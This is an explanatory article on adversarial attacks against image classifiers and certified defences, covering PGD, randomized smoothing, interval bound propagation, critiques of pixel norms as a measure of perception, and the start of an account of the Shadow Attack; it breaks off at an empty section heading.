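# Shadow attacks: adversarial images limited by statistical penalties instead of a norm ball

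## Norm balls and robustness certificates

The Shadow Attack alters images so that an image classifier mislabels them. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, aimed it at classifiers that back their answers with a mathematical guarantee, and these classifiers can issue that guarantee even for an attacked image. Earlier attacks mostly kept the numerical size of the alteration under a fixed cap. The Shadow Attack instead uses penalties to keep the alteration smooth and grey and to limit its average effect on brightness. The guarantees it targets, however, cover only alterations under a cap.

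A neural network classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, scores every label on a fixed list, and predicts the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. The attacked image is x + δ, where x is the original image and δ is the change, called the perturbation. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Much of this literature assumes that the attacker is white-box, meaning they know the network and all its parameters, and that they may add any sufficiently small δ.

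### Norms and the standard attack

"Small enough" needs a number, and a norm supplies one. The l-infinity norm of δ is the largest change to any single value:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, extended from three dimensions to thousands:

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of colour photographs in ten classes, is 32 pixels square and has 3,072 values. The usual l-infinity cap for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so every value may change by up to 8 of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. A perturbation that changes every value by the full 8 steps has an l2 norm of about 1.74, with values on a scale from 0 to 1. An l2 cap, unlike an l-infinity cap, allows larger changes to some pixels in exchange for smaller changes to others. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that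 an l2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

The norm ball of radius ε around x is the set of all images whose difference from x has a norm of at most ε. The standard attack looks for the worst image in the ball:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ denotes the network's parameters, y the correct label and L the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) placed this search inside a second one, in which the defender picks θ to minimise the average of the attacker's maximum loss. In practice, the defender attacks each batch of training images and then trains on the results. This is called adversarial training.

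The l-infinity ball was chosen as a natural candidate for a set of allowed changes that captures perceptual similarity between images, and richer notions of similarity were left to future work. Some limit is necessary, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly.

### Projected gradient descent

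The usual tool for the attacker's search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It climbs the loss; "descent" is in the name because climbing the loss amounts to descending its negative. For the l-infinity ball it runs like this:

1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives for each value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value went up a little.
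3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move every value by a fixed step η in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the ball. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, return it to the edge of its allowed range, and keep it between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2 for a set number of rounds. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the worst image.

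In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

For the l2 ball, the step follows the gradient itself, divided by its length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against 7 rounds of PGD with a step size of 2 and ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under 7 rounds of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 rounds.

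Those falling scores show the weakness of any such measurement. Robustness of this kind is empirical, meaning that no attack tried so far succeeds, and a better attack can only lower the score. Mądry and colleagues did collect evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, but they acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

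*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a small network on an image of a handwritten eight, with ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 iterations and 10 random restarts found no image that the network misclassified, but an exhaustive search of the same ball found one that it classified as a two.

Researchers have since adopted stronger, shared tests. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defended models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model at l-infinity 8/255 reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. The gain over 2017 is large, but the 75.28% is still an empirical figure for one norm and one ε.

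### What a certificate asserts

A certified defence replaces the hunt for an attack with a proof that none exists within some distance. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, give the formal version. A certificate for a classifier f at an input x is a radius R > 0 for which

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R

A certified radius R is sound if every image less than R away from x gets the same label as x. It is also complete if no larger radius is sound, which means that some image just beyond R gets a different label. For a two-label classifier with a flat boundary, the certified radius can be both. If the sign of w·x + b decides the label, that radius is the distance from x to the boundary, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

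Deep networks are much harder to verify. Exact verification is NP-hard, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes, so the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Some practical methods instead prove a radius smaller than the true one, and others prove a radius that holds only with high probability.

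The definition compares the classifier's outputs only with each other and doesn't use the correct label y. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a classifier that returns one particular class with probability 0.75 for every image. Randomized smoothing would certify this classifier on every image, but only one in ten of its labels would be correct on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally sized classes. Cullen and colleagues therefore describe the certificate as a bound on the distance to the nearest class-changing example. The common phrase "distance to the nearest adversarial example" assumes that the current label is correct.

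The definition also doesn't depend on where x came from. Suppose a classifier labels an image "dog" with a certified radius of 0.5. It then labels every image within 0.5 of that image "dog" too. If the image is an attacked version of an original within that distance, the original has the same label, so the attack hasn't changed it. The certificate therefore protects against small perturbations, but it guarantees nothing about the label of an original further than R from x.

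Research papers account for correctness by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies to at least a given radius. Checking correctness requires the test set's labels, whereas a deployed system has only a prediction and a certified radius R for each input.

### Randomized smoothing

The main route to l2 certificates for large networks is randomized smoothing. It starts from any base classifier f and builds a new classifier g that works by vote. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image, let f label the noisy copy, and repeat. The answer of g is the label that f gives most often:

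g(x) = the label c that maximises P(f(x + ξ) = c), where ξ ~ N(0, σ²I)

With σ = 0.5, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 norm of roughly 28, far larger than the certified radii, which are mostly around 1 or below. Ordinary training doesn't include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues train f on noisy images.

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label A, and pB the probability that it gives the runner-up label B. Shifting the image by δ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by the same amount. When ‖δ‖₂ is small relative to σ, the old and new distributions mostly overlap. This overlap provides the guarantee by limiting how much pA and pB can change.

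To find out how far, we have to consider the worst f consistent with pA and pB, because the proof assumes nothing else about f. An argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics identifies this f. It divides space with two flat boundaries perpendicular to δ, returning A for everything behind the first and B for everything beyond the second, which lies further along in the direction of the shift. Only the position along δ matters, so the problem is one-dimensional.

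Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For the region behind the first wall to hold a share pA of the cloud, the wall must stand at σΦ⁻¹(pA), measured from x. After the shift the centre of the cloud is closer to that wall by ‖δ‖₂, and the share of A drops to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

The shift also carries the cloud towards the region of B, whose share rises to

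Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

A stays ahead while the first expression exceeds the second. Since Φ always increases, it is enough to compare what stands inside the brackets, and solving for ‖δ‖₂ gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. For any δ longer than R, some base classifier has the same pA and pB, but adding δ changes g's output.

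Their implementation estimates only pA and assumes that a single rival took all the other votes, so that pB = 1 − pA. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula collapses to its usual form:

R = σΦ⁻¹(pA)

If pA = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64, because 90% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A perturbation of that norm, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, changes each colour value by about 3 on the 0–255 scale.

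The short form slightly understates the certified radius. If the runner-up really had only 5% of the votes, the full formula would give about 0.73. The short form also gives no positive radius when pA is one half or less, while the full formula still can. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains this difference.

Both forms grow with σ, but more noise also hides more of the image's content. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% ordinary accuracy with σ = 0.25, and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.00, they could certify a radius of 3.0 for 12% of images, but ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

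### The ceiling on the radius

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so it must be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first run the classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most likely class. They then run it on 100,000 fresh copies, count how many receive that class, and compute a lower confidence bound on pA that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001. This bound replaces pA in the formula. If it does not exceed one half, the classifier abstains. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, on a single graphics card of the time.

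Sampling puts a hard limit on R, however robust the classifier may be. Suppose all n copies get the same label. If the true probability is p, a unanimous vote occurs with probability pⁿ. Values of p for which pⁿ falls below α are too implausible to keep, and the smallest value that survives is α^(1/n). The largest radius anyone can certify is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With α = 0.001 this comes to:

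| Noisy copies n | Lower bound on pA after a unanimous vote | Largest certifiable radius | The same with σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of samples adds less to the certified radius than the one before. Cohen and colleagues round the last figure up to 4σ at about 100,000 samples, and Ghiasi and colleagues also give 4σ as the maximum. By the formula, a radius of 4σ needs about 218,000 samples. The number of samples limits the certified radius even for a base classifier that gives every image the same label, although its true radius is infinite.

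Because this growth is slow, n can be reduced with a fairly small loss of radius. According to *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024), cutting n from 10,000 to 1,000 on CIFAR-10 lowers the average radius by about 20%, close to the 23% drop in the ceiling. The loss over a whole data set depends on how often each value of pA occurs in it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) computes the average radius by weighting the radius at each pA by its frequency, counting the radius as zero where pA is below one half.

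### Interval bound propagation

For the l-infinity norm, the counterpart is interval bound propagation (IBP), which uses neither noise nor votes. An l-infinity ball is a box, since each value of the image can lie anywhere between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. IBP passes this box through the network layer by layer and computes lower and upper bounds on every neuron's output.

Most layers multiply their inputs by a matrix of weights W and add a vector b. If the incoming box has centre μ and half-width r, Gowal and colleagues compute the outgoing box as

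μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Absolute values are right because, in the worst case, every input moves in whichever direction does most harm. (The method has hardly changed: *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) still presents it as a box with a centre and an edge length.)

Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b + 1 from inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, each of which can vary by up to ε = 0.1. Its output interval has centre 0.8 and half-width 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the output must lie between 0.3 and 1.3. The network also applies simple functions between such layers, like the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Because these functions never decrease, applying them to the two ends of each interval gives the new bounds.

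At the last layer, IBP gives an interval for each label's score. If the lower end for the winning label is above the upper end for every other label, no image in the box can change the answer, and the classifier issues a certificate. Otherwise it issues none, even though the image may be safe. The user fixes ε in advance and gets a yes or no for that value, whereas smoothing returns a radius. An IBP certificate has no failure probability α, because the bound holds with certainty.

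IBP is imprecise because it treats neurons as if they varied independently. Suppose two neurons both copy an input that ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but IBP gives an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. These overestimates accumulate from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the final intervals can be too wide to prove anything.

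Gowal and colleagues solved this by training the network to learn weights for which the intervals stay narrow. They add a second term to the usual loss, computed from the worst-case scores, and raise ε slowly from zero. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. However, Cullen and colleagues note that IBP restricts the choice of architecture and requires heavy computation as networks grow, whereas smoothing works with almost any existing model.

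CROWN-IBP, the variant that Ghiasi and colleagues attacked in 2020, tightens the bounds during training. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019). A forward pass of plain IBP first computes an interval for every neuron. A backward pass then traces the difference between two labels' scores back to the pixels. Wherever a ReLU could be either on or off, the method encloses it between two straight lines. This bounds the score difference by a linear function of the image, which preserves some of the dependence between neurons that IBP loses. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues rely on this bound early in training and shift gradually to plain IBP.

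Their results also bound the worst-case error rate from both sides. The error rate under PGD is a lower bound, and the share of images whose correct label could not be proved is an upper bound. For their best CIFAR-10 network at l-infinity 8/255, PGD with 200 rounds produced errors on 65.42% of test images, and verification failed on 66.94%, so the true rate lies within that 1.5-point gap. The narrow gap came with a high error rate on unmodified images, 54.02%.

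Melis and colleagues report that all current leading methods for certified training combine adversarial training, which reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss, with IBP, which reduces an upper bound. In 2020, CROWN-IBP was the best certifiable l-infinity defence on CIFAR-10 that Ghiasi and colleagues knew of. Their l-infinity targets were the networks that Zhang and colleagues had released, 17 for each of the perturbation limits 2/255 and 8/255.

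## Early evidence that pixel norms misjudge what people see (2018 to 2020)

A norm ball stands in for a judgement that no formula captures, which is whether a person would still give the altered image its original label. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small pixel norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. A ball can therefore leave out large changes that no viewer would mind, or take in small changes that turn the picture into something else. Training on a ball that is too small gives no protection against harmless-looking changes outside it, while training on one that is too large teaches a network to keep the original label on images that people would label differently.

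### Large changes that leave the object recognisable

Shifting a photograph by one pixel makes almost no difference to a viewer, but it gives each pixel its neighbour's colour, which is a large change along every edge. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, used small rotations and shifts as an attack. A rotation plus a shift has only three parameters, an angle and two distances. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), they searched for a harmful combination in three ways: following the gradient, trying every point on a grid, and drawing several combinations at random and keeping the worst. Accuracy fell by 34% to 90%, depending on the network and the data set, even though the networks had trained on randomly transformed images. Following the gradient, the standard method inside a norm ball, did not reliably find the worst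 combination.

Sharif and colleagues measured two such images from CIFAR-10, a dog that a network classified as a cat and a horse that it classified as a truck. In both, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The l2 norm of the change was at least 15.83, about nine times the 1.74 that the usual l-infinity cap of 8/255 permits. The largest change to a single value was at least 0.87 of the full range, while that cap allows about 0.03.

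Colour gives an attacker more room still. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, described each pixel by its hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is colourfulness, and value is brightness, meaning the largest of the red, green and blue components. Their attack adds one number, δ_H, to the hue of every pixel and another, δ_S, to every saturation, and leaves the value alone:

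hue* = (hue + δ_H) mod 1, saturation* = clip(saturation + δ_S, 0, 1), value* = value

The "mod 1" wraps the hue around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps the saturation within its range. Because all pixels shift together, the result has none of the speckle that PGD leaves. The norm of the change can still be very large. For example, turning a pure red pixel pure green keeps its value at 1 but changes two of its three colour components by the full range.

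The search uses only the network's predictions, not its gradients. It draws the hue shift δ_H at random from the whole colour wheel, and the saturation shift δ_S from an interval that starts at zero and widens with each trial, which favours images with natural-looking saturation. It stops at the first misclassification or after 1,000 trials. On CIFAR-10, the attack cut the accuracy of VGG16, a standard undefended network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. A single random change of hue was enough for more than 14% of images. When the attack had to produce a particular wrong label, it worked on 35.4% of the images that the network had classified correctly.

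Hosseini and Poovendran also attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 rounds of PGD. Their colour-shift attack cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%, so training against small perturbations had given it almost no protection. Training a VGG16 network on colour-shifted images raised its accuracy under attack to 69.1%, but they expected it to remain vulnerable to other transformations. The weak point in their case is the evidence about human perception, because they inferred from psychological research that people name objects by shape more than by colour and ran no study of their own. *SCOOTER* (2025) later showed images from this attack to human raters.

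*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a cruder attack on a network trained by Mądry and colleagues. That network was trained on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, to resist l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues changed the background freely but left every pixel on or near the pen stroke alone. The digits remained legible, but the network's accuracy dropped to zero. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six tries to cause an error.

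The background changes have such large norms that a ball big enough to hold them would also hold images of other digits, so a defender cannot solve the problem by choosing a larger ε.

### Equal norms, unequal visibility

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examined why researchers relied on norms. Of the 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in their attacks, each with more than 100 citations. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because other papers did, and the rest offered no justification.

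Their experiment tested a whole family of norms at once. The p-norm of a perturbation is

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

which gives the l2 norm for p = 2 and approaches the l-infinity norm as p grows. If δ changes s values by exactly a steps each, its p-norm is a·s^(1/p). Two perturbations of this kind with the same s therefore have equal norms whenever a is equal, whichever p one picks. If any p-norm governed what people notice, viewers would notice both at the same a.

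Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, 299 pixels square, and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one step at a time until they could just see a difference. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks, in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy at step 20. On the cat, a change to the red component of 288 pixels became visible at a median of 62 steps when the pixels were scattered, but at 37 when they lay around the cat's eyes. On the panda, a change to 288 colour components became visible at 57.5 steps when it affected only the red component of 288 pixels, but at 31 when it affected all three components of 96 pixels. Either gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two changes in each pair have the same Lp norm at the same step, whatever the value of p, so either gap is enough to show that no Lp norm reliably measures what people see.

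The kind of change mattered as much as its place. On the macaw image, with pixel values from 0 to 255, people noticed PGD noise at a median l2 norm of 1,049. They noticed a loss of contrast, made by moving every value equally far towards the middle of its range, only at 4,402. The even change thus needed about four times the norm to be noticed, which fits the Shadow Attack's later emphasis on smooth changes over noise.

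Sen and colleagues tried three other measures, and none matched what people saw. Two were earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's, and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and local structure. The third was the distance between the activations that two images produce inside a classification network. For the macaw image, the median activation distance at which people just noticed a difference was 13.6 for PGD noise and 1.8 for scattered red dots, presumably because PGD is designed to disturb the network. The pixel norm with p = 3 came closest overall, but its value at that point still varied widely between perturbations.

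Three photographs are a small sample. Participants could also look back at the original at any time, whereas a content moderator usually has only the altered copy. The results help in judging whether an attack is invisible but provide little evidence about whether it preserves the label, because a visibly altered picture of a cat can still show a cat.

### Small changes that alter the label

Sharif and colleagues asked about labels directly. Each of their 399 online participants saw 25 small images and chose one of ten labels for each. One group saw unaltered images. Another saw ordinary adversarial examples, made to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool both the network and people. For the digits, the measure was the l0 norm, which counts how many pixels differ, and a member of the team edited them by hand. For the photographs, a gradient attack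 did the work. In the l2 test it started from an image with low structural similarity to the original, and in the l-infinity test it lowered that similarity after each step. The percentages give how often participants chose the correct original label:

| Norm and data set | Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
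| l2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Changing about 35 pixels of a digit was enough to make people read it as a different one, and they were nearly as confident in the new reading as others were in the old. The photographs are weaker evidence because the changes to them were larger than the 8/255 cap allows. An l2 norm of 6 is more than three times the most possible under that cap, and an l-infinity norm of 0.1 is about 25/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that fooling people may be impossible under tighter caps.

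Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, turned images of this kind into a weapon against robust networks. An invariance attack is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example: it changes the true label while the network's label stays the same. With O(x) for the label that people give, the attacker needs an x* such that

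f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

The simplest example is a classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before it looks at a digit. Most small changes disappear in the rounding, so the classifier is very robust in the l-infinity norm. But grey strokes that turn a one into a four for any human reader can also disappear, so that both digits round to the same image.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) developed the attack further on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Their program slightly rotates, shifts, shears and resizes training images of other digits, then picks the version closest to the digit under attack. For the l0 norm, it groups the pixels that differ into clusters and copies only the clusters that matter. Successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. For the l-infinity norm,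 it blends the original towards the chosen image as far as ε allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of labellers agreed on a new digit. With an l-infinity limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on 21% of images and the human editor on 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. For the l0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 successes in 100, but they also count 34 images that kept their label and 18 without a consensus, which leaves only 48. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 in their text.

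On the images that people had relabelled at ε = 0.3, an undefended network predicted the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that ε never did. At ε = 0.4, the undefended network predicted the new label in 51% of cases, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS, a defence that scores 60% against ordinary attacks of that size. Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks against increasingly large perturbations. As the perturbations grew, the networks resisted ordinary attacks better but matched people's labels less often on the invariance examples. This decline was already measurable in networks trained for an ε below 0.1.

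Certified robustness did not protect a network from these attacks. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced CROWN-IBP, had released an MNIST network that was provably correct on 87% of test images at an l-infinity radius of 0.4. On the 100 images altered by the program, this network kept the original test label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. People had given 37 of those images a new label, so a network that never changed its answer would score about the same. On the 50 images altered by hand, the network matched people only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the label stays constant throughout the ball, and in much of the ball that label is wrong.

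Geometry also shows that an l-infinity radius of 0.4 is too large for MNIST. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched the data set for close pairs of different digits, excluding images of the digit 1, and found a four and a nine only 0.76 apart. The image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so it lies in both balls of radius 0.4. Because a classifier gives that image a single label, it cannot be certifiably correct at radius 0.4 on both digits.

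For photographs, the evidence comes mostly from larger perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation with an l2 norm of 19, while random noise of the same norm was imperceptible. They also cite earlier work in which an l-infinity perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain, and other work that used 32/255 to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some defences of the time aimed for robustness to 32/255 and may well have trained networks to ignore real changes of label. None of these examples shows the problem at the standard CIFAR-10 bound of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image data set on which anyone had achieved robustness to large perturbations.

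### Why no radius avoids both errors

Tramèr and colleagues give a short argument that the problem lies deeper than a badly chosen ε. Let x₂ be the nearest image to x that has a different true label, and call its distance ε*. Suppose the norm misjudges similarity, so that some other image x₁ is further away than x₂ but still has the label of x. A defender now has two options:

- With ε at or below ε*, x₁ lies outside the ball, and robustness inside the ball does nothing to stop the network from mislabelling it.
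- With ε above ε*, x₂ lies inside the ball, and robustness forces the network to give it the label of x, which is wrong.

Robustness within a large ε guarantees an error, while a small ε only allows one, since a network might still label x₁ correctly for other reasons. The argument therefore shows that robustness within a norm ball of any radius is not enough to ensure correct labels, but not that every classifier must fail.

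The difficulty would disappear with a distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task. Anyone who had one could store a single example of each class and label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier defines such a distance, which is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 otherwise. Researchers can still look for measures that err less often than pixel norms, but they can't expect a perfect one before they have solved classification.

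Although an overly robust network gives so many wrong answers, it surprisingly doesn't do badly on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to data sets that are tidier than the real world. In MNIST, for example, the number of pixels brighter than one half helps to identify eights, and this feature remains useful under l-infinity noise of 0.4. A network can rely on this count, though people don't, and the test set won't reveal this.

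They also built an artificial task to make the point precise. The true label is the sign of a feature x₁, which equals +1/2 or −1/2. Another feature x₂, equal to +1 or −1, is almost unrelated to the label in general but nearly always agrees with it in the cleaned-up data. A classifier that reads only x₂ scores almost perfectly on that data and withstands any l-infinity perturbation up to 0.99. Yet a perturbation slightly larger than 1/2 can reverse x₁, and therefore the true label, without changing the classifier's answer. On MNIST, training with rotated and shifted digits made networks rely less on such shortcuts, but those trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than an undefended network.

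### What norm-bounded robustness is for

Whether this matters depends on what the norm ball was meant to achieve. Gilmer and colleagues took security as the goal and asked which real attackers need their changes to be invisible. They grouped attackers by what each can submit. The most constrained must produce an image indistinguishable from a given original. Others need only preserve the original's content, avoid suspicion, or include some particular content, and some can submit anything.

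Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example of an attacker who has to make changes people can't notice, but real cases of attackers with more freedom were easy to find. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers build images from scratch. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition has no original image to stay close to. Covering a stop sign with a bag or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and is more likely to succeed than the attack papers often mentioned, which alters the sign so subtly that only self-driving cars misread it.

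Gilmer and colleagues proposed a check called the test set attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the network gets an ordinary image wrong. Adversarial training often makes such errors more likely. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues mislabels 12.7% of unaltered test images, about twice the 6.4% of the undefended VGG16 that Hosseini and Poovendran attacked, though the two networks differ in both design and training. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence which raises ordinary error should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed in a separate passage, arguing that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and reuse them.

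Goodfellow also rejected the premise that norm balls are mainly about perception. Testing a network on unusual inputs requires knowing the right answers, and paying people to label every attacked image is slow and expensive. With a norm ball, researchers can instead give every image inside it the known label of the original image at its centre. For that purpose, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, and it does not matter whether anyone can see the perturbation. He called the norm ball a toy game for basic research and said that real attacks would fall outside it. He had hoped that a solution to the toy problem would carry over to harder ones, but the best defences were trained directly on the norm-ball test and failed elsewhere.

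If a norm ball is used to decide which altered images keep their original label, wrongly including an image is a more serious error than wrongly leaving one out. Leaving out rotations and colour shifts makes the test less complete, but the images it does cover are still scored correctly. When the ball includes digits that have been altered so that people read them as different digits, a network that gives the new, correct label is scored as wrong.

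In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), including both Goodfellow and Mądry, replied to the criticism. They conceded that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones, but defended the restriction because it is precise. Without a stated limit on the attacker, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute by replacing the whole image. They wrote that although passing a norm-bounded test doesn't imply robustness to realistic attacks, a model that fails it almost certainly lacks that robustness. This is because an attacker with more freedom can still use small perturbations.

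This argument holds only if every image in the ball keeps its true label. The studies described here give no reason to doubt this at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and a network that fails there has a real fault. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, some images in the ball no longer have their original label, so a high score is evidence against the network.

Carlini and colleagues also set the rule that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model. Success outside those limits is useful research, because it may show that the defence has little practical value, but it doesn't refute the defenders' claims. The Shadow Attack falls outside the threat model of norm-bounded defences because it puts no cap on the norm.

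The idea of a minimum test persisted in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), where Mangal, Leino and colleagues called norm-bounded robustness a minimal requirement for models in security-critical uses. They granted that the threat model is too weak, because real attackers don't respect the bound, and too strong, because it gives the attacker control over every input value. Like Tramèr and colleagues, they doubted that anyone could replace the norm with a formal definition of similar meaning. They also admitted that few practitioners use certified defences and that many deploy vulnerable models anyway.

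In the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) describe robustness within the norm ball as necessary but not sufficient, a view they credit to Gilmer and colleagues. They call small perturbations a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, though they consider it easier to study than the attacks on language models that followed. A bound makes sense for an image classifier because the correct answer depends on the input, so replacing a cat with a dog is not an attack. A language model should never give harmful help, whatever the prompt, so there is no original input to measure a distance from. Researchers who attack and defend language models therefore lack a shared limit for comparing results.

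Work on norm-based robustness tests for images continues. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) evaluates robustness with ensembles of minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label a network assigns, rather than the most damaging perturbation within a fixed norm bound ε.

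## The Shadow Attack's objective and penalties (2020)

An attacker who wants a certificate for a wrong label cannot stay close to the original image. A certificate covers every image within its radius R, so a correctly labelled original must lie further than R from the attacked image. Ghiasi and colleagues, who presented the attack at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020, therefore needed large changes that a viewer would still accept. They dropped the cap on the norm and put three penalties in its place:

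maximise L(θ, x + δ) − λc·C(δ) − λtv·TV(δ) − λs·Dissim(δ) over δ

L is the loss, as before. C measures the average size of the change in each colour channel, TV measures how rough the change is, and Dissim measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. The attacker chooses the three weights λ. The norm of δ has no explicit limit, but the final pixel values must still be between 0 and 1. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the method as a generalisation of PGD, which fits if a hard cap is treated as a penalty that is zero inside the norm ball and infinite outside it.

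### The loss for a smoothed classifier

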